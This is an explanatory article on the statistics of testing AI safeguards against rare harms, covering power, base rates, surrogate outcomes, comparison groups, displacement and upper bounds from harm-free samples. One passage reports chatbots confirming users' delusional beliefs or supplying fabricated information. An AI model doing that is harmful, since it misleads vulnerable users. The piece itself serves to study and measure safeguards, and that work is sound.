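# Statistical power for detecting rare harms when testing AI safeguards

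## Why rare harms are hard to measure

Statistical power is the probability that a test detects an effect of a stated size if the effect is real. Tests of AI safeguards, which are any measures for reducing harm from an AI system, often have very little power because the gravest harms may occur in only one conversation in ten thousand, or one in a million. A test of ordinary size therefore contains few or none of these harms. It can fail to detect the benefit of a safeguard that works well, and it can record no harms even when the safeguard is useless.

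In December 2025 Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude, described several safeguards for conversations about suicide and self-harm. It trains the model to respond with care to people in distress and gives it standing instructions for doing so. It also runs a classifier, a small AI model that scans conversations for signs of suicidal thoughts and brings up a banner with crisis helplines. Researchers can test a safeguard like these by comparing a group of conversations that have it with a group that lack it. Each group is called an arm of the test. The arms can come from two groups of real users, or from two versions of a model that answer the same prompts.

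### The basic quantities

Before the test starts, testers must decide what counts as an event, meaning one occurrence of the harm. An example is a reply that describes a method of self-harm to a person in crisis. The base rate is the share of interactions that contain an event when the safeguard is absent.

Suppose that each arm of a test holds 1,000 conversations, and that the testers find 20 events without the safeguard and 10 with it. The base rate is then 2%, and the rate with the safeguard is 1%. The relative reduction, the fraction of events that the safeguard removes, is 50%. The absolute reduction, the base rate minus the rate with the safeguard, is one percentage point, or 10 events per 1,000 conversations. Anthropic reported a similar reduction between two of its models. On requests that involved clear risk, Claude Opus 4.1 responded appropriately 97.2% of the time and the later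 Claude Opus 4.5 did so 98.6% of the time, so failures fell from 2.8% to 1.4%. That is a relative reduction of 50% and an absolute reduction of 1.4 percentage points. But every prompt in that comparison was risky. Most ordinary conversations have nothing to do with suicide, so among them the same relative reduction would mean a far smaller absolute reduction.

The difference between 20 and 10 could also be luck. If the safeguard did nothing, each of the 30 events would be equally likely to fall in either arm, and a split of 20 to 10 or worse would occur about one time in ten. Testers conventionally declare an effect only when chance alone would produce so large a difference less than 5% of the time. This 5% is the test's false-positive rate, the probability of declaring an effect when there is none. A split of 20 to 10 does not meet that standard. If the safeguard really does halve a 2% rate,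 a trial with 1,000 conversations in each arm has less than a 50% chance of detecting the effect. This probability is the trial's power, and trial designers usually aim for 80% or more.

A confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range. A 95% interval comes from a method whose intervals contain the true value in 95% of repeated samples. For 20 events in 1,000 conversations, the interval runs from about 1.3% to 3.1%, and for 10 events, from about 0.5% to 1.8%.

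### Rarity and scale

A rate of 2% is high for a serious harm. A hypothetical chat service might instead produce a harmful response in 1 of every 10,000 conversations, and a safeguard might truly halve that rate to 1 in 20,000. The relative reduction is still 50%, but the absolute reduction is only 5 events in 100,000 conversations. If the service handles a million conversations a day, the safeguard prevents about 50 harmful responses daily, or some 18,000 a year. A test of 1,000 conversations will still almost never detect this reduction, as the following figures show. They assume that the test conversations are independent and resemble real use.

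| True rate of the harm | Average events per day at 1 million conversations a day | Chance that 1,000 test conversations contain none |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10,000 | under 0.01% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 37% |
| 1 in 10,000 (no safeguard) | 100 | 90% |
| 1 in 20,000 (with safeguard) | 50 | 95% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 | 99.9% |

At a rate of one in a million, the service produces about one harmful event a day, but the test finds none 999 times out of 1,000. In the two middle rows, a clean run is almost as likely without the safeguard (90%) as with it (95%), so it provides almost no evidence about whether the safeguard works. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) derives the general rule that, at a fixed test size, a clean result provides less evidence the rarer the harm is. Kaur compares this to early drug approval, when the absence of side effects in small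 trials was treated as evidence of safety. The failures that followed, including thalidomide, led to the modern requirement for adequately powered trials.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) puts typical evaluation sets at hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models receive billions a day. Test prompts may differ from what users send, and that alone can hide a failure. But Jones and colleagues point out that the difference in volume is enough to hide one even if the test prompts match real use perfectly, because more attempts to get instructions for making chlorine gas raise the chance that at least one succeeds.

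Some of the rarity comes from variation in the model's answers rather than in users' questions. A language model picks its words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce many refusals and then a harmful reply. Jones and colleagues found that many queries have a small but non-zero probability, often below 1%, of eliciting the unwanted behaviour. If a prompt produces a harmful answer once in 200 tries on average, a tester who tries it once will miss the problem 99.5% of the time, but if 1,000 users send it, about five will get the harmful answer. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) mainly criticises evaluators for searching for dangerous inputs while neglecting the range of outputs each input can produce.

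A larger test can measure rarer harms, but only down to a certain frequency. Even OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), which draws on about 1.3 million real conversations, gives 1 in 200,000 messages as the lowest frequency its method can be expected to measure.

### What developers have published

Few real figures exist for how often risky conversations occur. The best known come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025). OpenAI estimates that 0.07% of users active in a given week and 0.01% of messages show possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania. About 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. About 0.15% of weekly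 users and 0.03% of messages show possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. These groups overlap because one person may show more than one kind of risk.

On a very large service, a small percentage of users can be a large number of people. Gizmodo calculated that 0.07% of users was about 560,000 people a week, and that 0.01% of some 18 billion weekly messages was 1.8 million. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reports that ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users by February 2026. If the percentages had stayed the same, about 630,000 people a week would have shown possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 1.35 million would have shown explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent.

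All of these rates measure how often conversations are risky, not how often ChatGPT responds harmfully. Someone who writes about suicidal plans and receives a careful reply with a helpline number counts toward the 0.15%, though the system has done that person no harm. A perfect safeguard on the model's replies could therefore leave the 0.15% unchanged. Calculating the rate of harmful responses also requires the share of risky messages that the model handles badly. If that share were one in five (an invented figure), the 0.05% of messages with suicidal indicators would lead to harmful responses to 0.01% of all messages, or 1 in 10,000. OpenAI gave the relative reduction in replies that fell short of its standards, but not their rate in real use, so an outsider cannot calculate the absolute reduction.

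The estimates are also fragile. OpenAI warns that they may change materially, because with events this uncommon even small differences in method have a large effect on the result. It compares the problem to a medical test for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. The arithmetic is easy to check. A classifier that wrongly flags 1% of harmless conversations will raise about 100 false alarms in 10,000 conversations, next to a single real case. (That 1% is the classifier's own false-positive rate, a different thing from the 5% risk that a whole trial announces an effect where none exists.)

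Newer and more detailed figures for Claude come from *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), which used AI models to classify 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from mid-December 2025. About one in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable, which is again a rate of risky conversations. Severe "reality distortion potential" appeared in 0.076%. This is closer to a rate of harmful responses, since the category covers cases where the assistant confirms delusional beliefs or supplies fabricated information. Sharma and colleagues estimate that, at this rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such conversations daily.

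Sharma and colleagues found signs that a distorted belief had actually taken hold, for instance because the user had acted on it, in 0.048% of 1.5 million conversations, or about 720. The 95% confidence interval is narrow, from 0.045% to 0.052%, because there were so many cases. With 15,000 conversations and seven such cases, the same method would give roughly 0.02% to 0.10%, a range too wide to tell a halving of the rate from no change. The relative width of the interval depends far more on the number of cases than on the number of conversations. Even a narrow interval doesn't cover every source of error. The study's screening step missed at least a tenth of the conversations with any moderate or severe rating, which is more than the margin of about 7% on either side of the estimate. Sharma and colleagues consider their figures for actual distortion a probable lower bound, because users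 who come to regret a decision may never return to the chat to mention it.

Published rates of bad responses are rare, but Snap, the company behind Snapchat, reported in 2023 that 0.01% of the replies from its chatbot My AI were "non-conforming". That is 1 in 10,000, the same rate as on the invented chat service. However, Snap counted any text with references to violence, illicit drugs, sexually explicit terms and much else, and replies that repeated a user's inappropriate words were among the most common cases, so the figure is hard to compare with a rate of serious harm.

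OpenAI has since published little that would update its shares. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, May 2026) calls the dangerous cases uncommon but gives no number, and it reports safety gains on deliberately difficult test conversations. In the autumn, OpenAI disclosed more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026. It gave no baseline, as Rijo (2026) noted in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, so the count can't be converted to a rate. If the count rises next quarter, the cause could be more danger, more users or more thorough detection. The Community Safety Report that OpenAI plans to publish in 2027, according to Constantin (2026) in *ChatGPT teen safety*, may include better figures.

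### Below a limit, or lower than before

A tester may want to know whether the rate of harm is below some limit, or whether the safeguard lowered that rate. Answering these two questions takes very different amounts of data.

Showing that a harm's rate is below some limit takes only one set of prompts. If the true rate were 1%, 299 prompts would produce no harmful events less than 5% of the time, so seeing none is fair evidence that the rate is lower. Kaur notes that AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful prompts, is large enough for this purpose. Detecting that a safeguard has halved a 1% rate, with 80% power and a 5% false-positive rate, takes about 4,700 prompts with the safeguard and another 4,700 without it, roughly thirty times the 299 needed for the limit. The comparison needs more prompts because chance affects both counts and because the difference between the two rates is smaller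 than the base rate.

On the invented chat service, about 30,000 conversations without an event would be fair evidence of a rate below 1 in 10,000. The safeguard would often fail this test even with a true rate of 1 in 20,000, because a sample of that size would contain at least one event more than three times out of four. In a comparison with 30,000 conversations in each arm, the expected counts are three events without the safeguard and one and a half with it. In almost a third of such trials, the arm with the safeguard will have at least as many events as the other arm, even though the safeguard halves the rate. With 100,000 conversations in each arm, the expected counts are ten and five, but if the safeguard had no effect, 15 events would still split at least that unevenly about 30% of the time. A trial with 80% power needs roughly 470,000 conversations in each arm.

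Whether a safeguard reduces harm is a separate question from whether the service's rate of harm is within a set limit. A service with a base rate of 1 in 50,000 meets a limit of 1 in 10,000 even if its safeguard does nothing. If a safeguard halves a rate of 1 in 10,000, the new rate is still five times a limit of 1 in 100,000.

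## Deciding what counts as prevented harm

A harm that a safeguard prevents never happens, so nobody can count it. Testers can count the harmful responses that a chat service still produces, but the number prevented is how many more the same conversations would have produced without the safeguard. Statisticians describe this with two potential outcomes for each conversation. Y₁ is 1 if an event would occur with the safeguard in place and 0 otherwise, and Y₀ is defined the same way without the safeguard. The effect of the safeguard on that conversation is Y₁ − Y₀, so a value of −1 means that it prevented an event.

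Testers can observe only one of the two outcomes, Y₁ or Y₀, in any single case. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, called this the "Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference" and illustrated it with a fourth grader who spends a year on either a new arithmetic programme or the standard one. The child gets one test score at the end of the year, and nobody can know what the score would have been on the other programme. Holland described two ways around the problem. One is to assume that nothing else changed. Someone who flicks a switch and sees the light come on assumes that the room would otherwise have stayed dark, which is reasonable unless the light has been flickering by itself. Replaying a logged conversation with and without a safeguard rests on a similar assumption, and it can cover the model's reply but not what the user does afterwards. The other way is to estimate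 the average effect instead of the effect in a single case. The average of Y₁ − Y₀ equals the average of Y₁ minus the average of Y₀, so testers can estimate the two averages from different people.

A safeguard's average effect can hide harms that the safeguard causes. Schwartz, Gatto and Campbell (2012), in *Extending the sufficient component cause model*, sort people into four types by their potential outcomes, and the same types apply to conversations. In a "doomed" conversation the event occurs with or without the safeguard, and in an "immune" one it occurs in neither case. A "preventive" conversation has an event only if the safeguard is absent, and a "causal" one only if it is present. Random assignment gives both arms the same mix of types on average, so the difference between the arms is the preventive share minus the causal share. On the invented chat service, where a safeguard lowers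 harmful responses from 100 to 50 per million conversations, the totals would be the same whether it prevented 50 and caused none or prevented 70 and caused 20. It could cause harmful responses if, perhaps, a blunt refusal provoked some users into pressing the model until it complied.

The comparison also depends on the stable unit treatment value assumption, which Schwartz and colleagues discuss. It requires that everyone who gets the treatment gets the same treatment, and that one person's treatment does not affect another's outcome. A company that rewrites its crisis message halfway through a test violates the first requirement. Randomising conversations rather than users can easily violate the second. A user whose request the filter blocks can open a new conversation, which has an even chance of being assigned to the arm without the filter. If the model then gives the harmful answer,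 the harm is counted in the unfiltered arm, and the filter looks more effective because a user got around it. Assigning each user to one arm for the whole test avoids most of this, though a user can still borrow a friend's account.

### From a blocked reply to a prevented injury

Companies can easily count how often a filter blocks something, but that count is a poor measure of prevented harm. Suppose the safeguard on the invented service is a filter on the model's replies, and it blocks 200 replies per million conversations. Of these, 120 are harmless. The other 80 are harmful, but in 30 of those conversations the user rephrases the request and gets a harmful answer anyway. The filter also misses harmful replies in 20 other conversations. It therefore reduces the number of conversations with harmful replies from 100 to 50, and that reduction of 50 is only a quarter of the number of blocks.

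The model usually handles risky messages well. When it does give a harmful response, that response leads to injury only if the user acts on it and the act does damage. Some people who don't get a harmful answer would never have acted on it, while others find the same answer on another chatbot or a website.

The table uses invented figures to show how many of a million conversations reach each step in this chain. One risky conversation in five contains a harmful response, one harmful response in 20 leads to an action, and one action in five causes an injury. The filter stops 50 users from getting a harmful response, but 30 of them find it elsewhere and are as likely as anyone else to act on it. Of the 20 who never get it, one would have acted on it.

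| Link in the chain | Cases without the safeguard | Cases with it | Relative reduction | Conversations protected per case prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky message | 500 | 500 | 0% | none prevented |
| Harmful response | 100 | 50 | 50% | 20,000 |
| Action, wherever the user found the answer | 5 | 4 | 20% | 1,000,000 |
| Injury | 1 | 0.8 | 20% | 5,000,000 |

In five million conversations, the filter blocks 1,000 replies and prevents one injury. This doesn't make the filter worthless, but a company that reported "1,000 harms prevented" would overstate the number by a factor of 1,000.

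For some harms, such as a fake sexual image of a real person, the injury can occur as soon as somebody makes the image, so testers can count the harmful response itself. With advice on self-harm or weapons, the injury comes later, if someone acts on the advice. Testers should therefore say before the test which step between the response and the injury they are counting, whether the unit is a message, a conversation or a person, and how long after the conversation an action still counts.

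The last column of the table gives what doctors call the number needed to treat, the reciprocal of the absolute reduction. For harmful responses the absolute reduction is 1/10,000 − 1/20,000 = 1/20,000, so the service must protect 20,000 conversations to prevent one harmful response. Cook and Sackett (1995), in *The number needed to treat*, recommended the measure because relative reductions don't show how much a treatment achieves. In their example, drugs for high blood pressure lowered the risk of stroke by 40% in two groups of patients. In the group with moderate hypertension the five-year risk fell from 20% to 12%, so doctors had to treat about 13 people to prevent one stroke. In the group with mild hypertension it fell from 1.5% to 0.9%, so they had to treat 167.

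If the relative reduction stays the same, a base rate 100 times higher makes the number needed to treat 100 times smaller. If one in 100 conversations would contain a harmful response, the invented safeguard would need to cover only 200 conversations to prevent one such response. The number also depends on the unit. If each user has 500 conversations a year, the original 20,000 conversations correspond to 40 users, so protecting 40 users for a year prevents one harmful response.

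Testers can measure a safeguard's drawbacks on the same scale. The filter blocks 120 harmless replies per million conversations, or 2.4 for each harmful response it prevents. This matters little if the user only has to ask again, but it matters more if the blocked reply was good advice to someone in distress. Cook and Sackett likewise argue that when a patient's risk is low, even halving it may not justify a drug's toxicity and cost.

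In a small test, the number needed to treat can be very imprecise. In the earlier example of 20 events against 10, with 1,000 conversations in each arm, the estimate is 100. The 95% interval for the absolute reduction runs from slightly below zero to about 2.1 percentage points. The number needed to treat could therefore be as low as 48, and it has no upper limit because the data are compatible with a safeguard that prevents nothing.

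### When an easier count stands in for the harm

With the figures in the table, a trial that counted injuries would need about 350 million conversations in each arm for 80% power, while one that counted harmful responses would need 470,000. Testers therefore have good reason to count a surrogate outcome, an event earlier in the chain that stands in for injury. Medicine also relies on surrogates, and one of its most instructive failures with them involved heart attack survivors.

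Heart attack survivors with frequent extra heartbeats from the lower chambers of the heart were known to be at higher risk of sudden death. Drugs could suppress the extra beats, and the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested whether this saved lives. According to its *Preliminary report* (1989), 2,309 patients first tried the drugs, and the 1,727 whose extra beats a drug suppressed were then randomly assigned to that drug or a placebo. So every patient in the comparison had already met the surrogate outcome, suppression of the extra beats.

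By the end of March 1989, 56 of 730 patients taking encainide or flecainide had died, against 22 of 725 on placebo, and the investigators stopped that part of the trial. *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1991) gives the final count, after an average of ten months, as 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs (8.3%) and 26 among 743 on placebo (3.5%), or about one extra death for every 21 patients treated. Deaths from arrhythmia, which the drugs should have prevented, numbered 43 on the drugs and 16 on placebo. Other cardiac deaths numbered 17 and 5, and deaths from other causes 3 and 5. Nonlethal events such as fainting and repeat heart attacks were about equally common in both groups, so counting only those would not have revealed the danger.

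A chatbot safeguard could go wrong in similar ways. The National Academies' *Perspectives on Biomarker and Surrogate Endpoint Evaluation* (2011) reproduces a scheme by the biostatisticians Thomas Fleming and David DeMets with four reasons why surrogates fail. Suppose that testers use harmful replies as a surrogate for self-harm:

- The surrogate may not lie on the path to the harm at all. Testers might count replies that name a method of self-harm, when the injuries come from long conversations that deepen a user's despair without naming any.
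- The harm may have several paths, of which the safeguard closes only the one that testers count. A filter could remove instructions and leave encouragement untouched.
- The safeguard may work by a path that the surrogate does not register. If a helpline banner persuades people to phone, it can prevent injuries while the number of harmful replies stays the same, and the test will wrongly suggest that it is useless.
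- The safeguard may have a separate effect of its own. A cold refusal might drive away someone who was talking about suicidal thoughts for the first time.

The arrhythmia drugs seem to fit the last case best, although the final report says that the mechanism behind the deaths was unknown.

DeMets's *Role of Surrogate Outcome Measures in Clinical Trials* gives two conditions for a valid surrogate. It must predict the real outcome, and it must capture all of the treatment's effects on that outcome. The second condition can be written as P(T | S, Z) = P(T | S), where T is the true outcome, S is the surrogate and Z is the trial arm. Once testers know a person's surrogate result, knowing the person's arm should not change their estimate of the person's risk. Extra heartbeats met the first condition because people who had them died more often, but they failed the second because a patient whose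 extra beats had stopped on encainide was in more danger than the heartbeat recording suggested.

Correlation in ordinary use is therefore weak support. Stronger support would come from a series of randomised trials in which the safeguards that cut harmful replies most also cut self-harm most. Even then, the result might not carry over to a new kind of safeguard. *When Can Intermediate Outcomes Be Used as Surrogate Outcomes*, a guide in the medical journal JAMA, warns that short-term measures such as tumour shrinkage are likely to miss important longer-term effects of checkpoint inhibitors, cancer drugs that act through the immune system. Similarly, a surrogate that worked for retrained models might mislead testers about crisis messages, which act on the user rather than the reply.

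### Choosing a comparison group

Nobody can observe what would have happened without the safeguard, so testers need a comparison group of users who don't have it. Random assignment is the most reliable way to get one. *Reducing sexual predation and victimization through warnings and awareness among high-risk users* (Takano, Nishiguchi and Toriumi, 2025) describes an unusually large example from Pigg Party, a Japanese avatar chat app where about two-thirds of the players are teenagers. The app's operator divided all players at random into two groups from February to June 2022. Each day a model ranked players by their risk of breaking the rules against sexual grooming and by their risk of being groomed. In one group, up to 200 high-risk players a day received a message that warned of trouble and repeated the rules. Players in the other group received no message, however high their risk.

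In the first two weeks, the rate of violations among high-risk women was 22% lower with the message, and in weeks nine to twelve it was still 14% lower. Takano and colleagues found no clear effect among men. The outcome was a surrogate because it included only violations that moderators detected. If the message led some players to hide their behaviour better, detected violations would fall without any gain in safety. But both groups used the same app in the same months under the same moderators, so a holiday or a change in moderation should have affected them alike.

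A company that wants to launch a safeguard immediately can instead keep a small random holdout of users without it. If the hypothetical service holds out 1% of users, that group has about 10,000 conversations and an average of one harmful response a day, so collecting a useful count takes a long time. But the holdout can run for months, long enough to show whether users learn to get around the safeguard.

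In a staggered rollout, everyone gets the safeguard, but at different times. A service with ten regions might add the safeguard to one region each week, in random order. Testers then compare protected and unprotected regions within the same week, so that a change affecting the whole service does not distort the result. No user waits longer than the rollout would have taken anyway. But the comparison weakens as the unprotected regions run out, and with only ten regions, one unusual region can change the result a lot. If the company starts with the regions it is most worried about instead of choosing at random, the early and late regions differ from the start.

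Comparing the same service before and after the launch takes the least effort, but it is also the easiest comparison to get wrong. Suppose the invented service installs a safeguard that does nothing. Before the launch, it has a million conversations a day. About 10,000 of them are with people in distress and produce 80 harmful responses, and the rest produce 20. In the month of the launch, the company signs a contract that adds a million office conversations a day, with another 20 harmful responses. The service now has 120 harmful responses in two million daily conversations, so the rate has fallen by 40%, from 100 to 60 per million.

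In the same month, the company's reviewers adopt a stricter definition of the event. They used to count any reply that named a method of self-harm, and now they count only replies with usable instructions, which removes 30% of the cases. The recorded total falls to 84 a day in two million conversations, or 42 per million. The useless safeguard appears to have cut harm by 58%, more than the real one would, even though harmful responses under the old definition have risen from 100 to 120 a day.

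Testers could correct both errors by applying the new definition to the old conversations and by comparing people in distress only with other people in distress. But they can adjust only for changes they know about. Timing can also distort the comparison, because companies often add a safeguard after an unusually bad month, and the next month is usually better with or without it. With random assignment, all of these changes would affect both arms.

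### Warnings on a pornography website

A user who meets a safeguard in one place may go to another. Criminologists call this displacement, and it is hard to measure because a website's operator sees only what happens on that website. An evaluation of warnings on Pornhub shows both this difficulty and the weaknesses of comparisons over time.

In February 2021 the site began warning users in the United Kingdom who searched for terms associated with child sexual abuse material that the material is illegal, and referring them to Stop It Now, an anonymous support service. In March 2022 it added a simple chatbot alongside the warning, with the same referral. Scanlan, Prichard and colleagues (2024), in *reThink Chatbot Evaluation*, analysed search data from July 2021 to August 2023 and records from the Stop It Now helpline and the chatbot.

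Pornhub displayed 4,400,960 warnings, but this is not a count of people stopped from searching, because each warning followed a search that somebody had already made and one person could trigger many. WIRED presented a count of that size as people stopped in its headline, *A Pornhub Chatbot Stopped Millions From Searching for Child Abuse Videos*. The number of warnings is also uncertain. The chatbot's records show about 2.8 million displays between March 2022 and August 2023, while the site's analytics show 2.2 million. The chatbot's 2.8 million displays led to 1,656 requests for information, 490 visits to the Stop It Now website and some 68 identified calls or chats with the helpline, about one for every 41,000 displays. The last figure is approximate because some callers had seen warnings on other sites.

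The best evidence for an effect comes from a month in which the chatbot was mostly off. Scanlan and colleagues compared July 2022, when the site showed both a warning and the chatbot, with July 2021, when it showed only the warning, and July 2023, when the chatbot was off for most of the month. The share of searches that triggered a warning was 101 per 100,000 in 2021, 80 in 2022 and 88 in 2023. Both differences from July 2022 were statistically significant, but the rate with the chatbot was 20% below the earlier July and only 8% below the later one, so something besides the chatbot must have changed. The site had altered the wording of the warning twice in the spring of 2023. The Internet Watch Foundation's *rethink chatbot evaluation* also notes that the list of more than 28,000 banned terms is constantly being updated, so the definition of a search that triggers a warning was changing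 too. The significance tests also treat each day as independent evidence, although all the days of one July share the same users, wording and list of terms.

The evaluation could establish less about the original warning than about the chatbot. Scanlan and colleagues had no data from before February 2021, so they could not compare against a period without a warning. They point out that 82% of the sessions that triggered a warning triggered only one, and take this as a sign that most people stopped. However, a session is tied to one browser on one device, and 69% of these sessions lasted less than a day. Someone who returned in a private window or on a phone would appear as a new session.

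Displacement would also look like success, because a person who concluded from the warning that Pornhub did not have the material and searched elsewhere would leave the same record as a person who gave up. Scanlan and colleagues acknowledge this and conclude that the warnings reduced searches on the site. The data support that conclusion reasonably well for the chatbot, but we cannot tell from them whether anyone viewed less abuse material, let alone whether fewer children came to harm.

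Experiments with random assignment supply the missing baseline. Prichard, Scanlan and colleagues (2022), in *Warning messages to prevent illegal sharing of sexual images*, built a men's fitness website with an advertisement for a fake pornography site, which offered free access to anyone who uploaded a sexual image of a woman. Of the 528 visitors who clicked on the advertisement, 102 saw no warning, and 61 of them (60%) tried to enter the fake site. Another 177 first saw a text warning that sharing sexual images of people who look under 18 is a crime, and 76 of them (43%) tried to enter. The remaining 249 saw the warning with an animation, and 94 of them (38%) tried to enter. The text warning deterred about one in six of the visitors who saw it.

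That is good evidence that a warning changes what people click on, but a click is still a surrogate for harm. No visitor could upload anything, some were probably just curious, and those who turned back could have found a real site of the same kind a minute later. CrimeSolutions, the US Department of Justice's register of crime-prevention programmes, rates such warnings "Effective" based on this trial and an earlier one that used legal pornography as a proxy for abuse material.

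Interviews with offenders cannot replace a comparison. In *Pathways and Prevention for Indecent Images of Children Offending*, which studied people arrested over such images, most participants said they had never seen a warning online, and those who had seen one carried on regardless. But people deterred by a warning are much less likely to be arrested, so such a sample leaves out most of them.

To capture displacement, testers have to count harm wherever it occurs. They could ask volunteers to record their use of every chatbot and search engine, although people who plan to do harm are unlikely to volunteer. If the safeguard is introduced region by region, they could compare hospital admissions for self-harm between regions, which would include injuries to users who had gone to another service. For most safeguards, though, the effect would be tiny compared with the usual number of admissions.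 Testers who cannot measure displacement can still state how much of it would cancel the benefit. In the invented example, 30 of the 50 users spared a harmful answer found it elsewhere, and the reduction in injuries shrank from 50% to 20%. If 45 had found it elsewhere, the reduction would have been 5%.

### Whether to withhold a safeguard

Everyone in a comparison group lacks a protection that might have helped them, and critics can reasonably ask what entitles a company to withhold it. The usual defence is that nobody yet knows whether the protection works. In the arrhythmia trial, the patients on placebo were safer than those on the drug, although doctors could have argued that it was wrong to deny people at risk of sudden death a drug that visibly calmed their hearts. Without the placebo group, the extra deaths would have been very hard to distinguish from those that heart disease causes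 anyway.

Running a trial can also lead to less harm than skipping it. With 470,000 conversations in each arm, the invented service could finish the trial in about a day. The unprotected arm would have about 47 harmful responses, of which the safeguard would have prevented 23 or 24. If the company skipped the trial and dropped the safeguard because it annoyed users, there would be 50 more harmful responses every day. If it instead kept a useless safeguard, users would face needless refusals, and the company would have less reason to look for something better.

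The objections are serious, though. Patients normally agree to enter a drug trial, whereas users of an app have at most accepted its terms of service. The operator of Pigg Party relied on its terms and privacy policy, and an ethics committee at the University of Tokyo judged that the analysis did not need its review because the analysis had no impact on players. The result makes that reasoning awkward, because if the message protected women for twelve weeks, going without it made a difference. Many of the players were also teenagers whom the operator's model had just identified as at high risk. In the operator's favour, it was trying out a new message and limited it to 200 players a day, so most players would have gone without it in any case.

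Consent from users would also leave out the other people a safeguard protects. A child in an abuse image has no say in whether the person searching for it sees a warning. Prichard and colleagues avoided this problem by using a fake site with images of adult models, but the outcome they measured was therefore less directly related to the crime. They watched visitors covertly, with an ethics committee's approval, because people who knew about the experiment would have behaved differently.

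Some designs reduce the conflict. Researchers tested new scam warnings against the existing one on Alipay, a Chinese payment platform. *Mental States* reports that more than 4 million users in risky transactions saw the usual warning, while 43,015 saw one new version and 153,470 saw another. Everyone in the comparison saw a warning, although nobody gave additional consent. But such a trial shows only whether a new warning works better than the old one, so two useless warnings would produce the same result as two equally effective ones.

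A company might also protect its highest-risk users in both arms. On the invented service, before the office contract, the 10,000 daily conversations with people in distress account for 80 of the 100 harmful responses. Excluding those conversations from the comparison would remove most of the events, and the result would not apply to the people who most need the safeguard. A stopping rule loses less information. The testers decide in advance how large a difference, in either direction, will end the trial early, and someone outside the company monitors the counts.

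The case for randomly withholding a safeguard depends on how much is already known and who bears the risk. Withholding is hard to justify when a system has identified a particular person in immediate danger and the safeguard is a helpline number, since showing the number has almost no downside. Testers can compare two wordings of the message instead. Withholding is easier to justify for a new filter that blocks more harmless replies than harmful ones. Users might be better off without the filter, and a short randomised trial exposes fewer of them to that risk than a launch to everyone.

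## What a test with few or no harms can show

Testing whether the rate of harm is below a set limit requires only one sample of conversations, so nobody has to go without the safeguard. The best possible result is a sample with no harms, and a larger sample with that result can support a lower limit.

### The rule of three

Suppose that every conversation has the same probability p of containing an event, independently of the others. One conversation is clean with probability 1 − p, so n conversations are all clean with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean sample would occur only 5% of the time:

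(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so the 95% upper bound on p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For example, an audit that found no harms in 20,000 mental-health conversations would give an upper bound of about 1 in 6,700. For 99% confidence, the bound is about 4.6/n.

In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) urged surgeons to remember the rule of three when a published report lists no complications, or when they have had no disasters with a procedure themselves. A surgeon who has done 50 operations without complications can rule out only complication rates above about 6%.

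If the sample contains one event, the 95% upper bound is the rate at which one event or none would occur 5% of the time. The number of rare events closely follows a Poisson distribution with mean m = np, so the condition is e⁻ᵐ(1 + m) = 0.05, which gives m ≈ 4.74. The same method gives the bounds for two and three events.

| Events found | 95% upper bound | Bound after 30,000 conversations | Conversations needed for a bound of 1 in a million |
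|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00/n | 1 in 10,000 | 3.0 million |
| 1 | 4.74/n | 1 in 6,300 | 4.7 million |
| 2 | 6.30/n | 1 in 4,800 | 6.3 million |
| 3 | 7.75/n | 1 in 3,900 | 7.8 million |

The Clopper-Pearson method does the same calculation with the binomial distribution, which is exact for samples of any size. For one event in 100 conversations it gives 4.66%, against 4.74% from the Poisson formula, and in samples of tens of thousands the difference is negligible. These bounds are all one-sided. A two-sided 95% interval allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end, so its upper end for a sample with no harms is 3.7/n. Testers should state which kind they report.

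The rule of three can mislead people who compare safeguards. Suppose one filter lets through no harmful replies in 1,000 attempts and another lets through one. Someone who applies the rule to the first but reports the observed rate for the second would list them at 3 in 1,000 and 1 in 1,000, so the filter with the better result would look worse. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* criticises the rule for inviting this mixture of methods and for becoming even more pessimistic when people add several bounds together. If 30,000 conversations contain none of ten kinds of harm, the ten separate bounds add up to 1 in 1,000, even though the same sample supports a bound of 1 in 10,000 for all ten kinds together.

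### How much prior beliefs matter

A Bayesian analysis can give the probability that the true rate is below a given value. The 95% in a 95% upper bound is not that probability. The analysis requires the tester to supply a prior, a distribution that describes how plausible each rate seemed before the test. A gamma distribution with parameters a and b is a convenient choice. After x events in n conversations, the updated distribution is a gamma with parameters a + x and b + n, so the prior has the same effect as data from an earlier test with a events in b conversations.

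A flat prior (a = 1, b = 0) treats all rates as equally plausible and reproduces the rule of three. The Jeffreys prior (a = ½, b = 0) is another standard way to express ignorance. The table compares these with two priors that add hypothetical evidence from an earlier version of the service.

| Prior | 95% upper bound after 30,000 clean conversations |
|---|---|
| Flat | 1 in 10,000 |
| Jeffreys | 1 in 15,600 |
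| Flat, plus 10 events in 100,000 earlier conversations | 1 in 7,700 |
| Flat, plus no events in 100,000 earlier conversations | 1 in 43,000 |

The test is the same in every row, but the highest bound is more than five times the lowest. Even the flat and Jeffreys priors give bounds that differ by a factor of about 1.6. With ten events in the new test, these bounds would be 17.0/n and 16.3/n, only 4% apart, because the data would outweigh the choice of prior.

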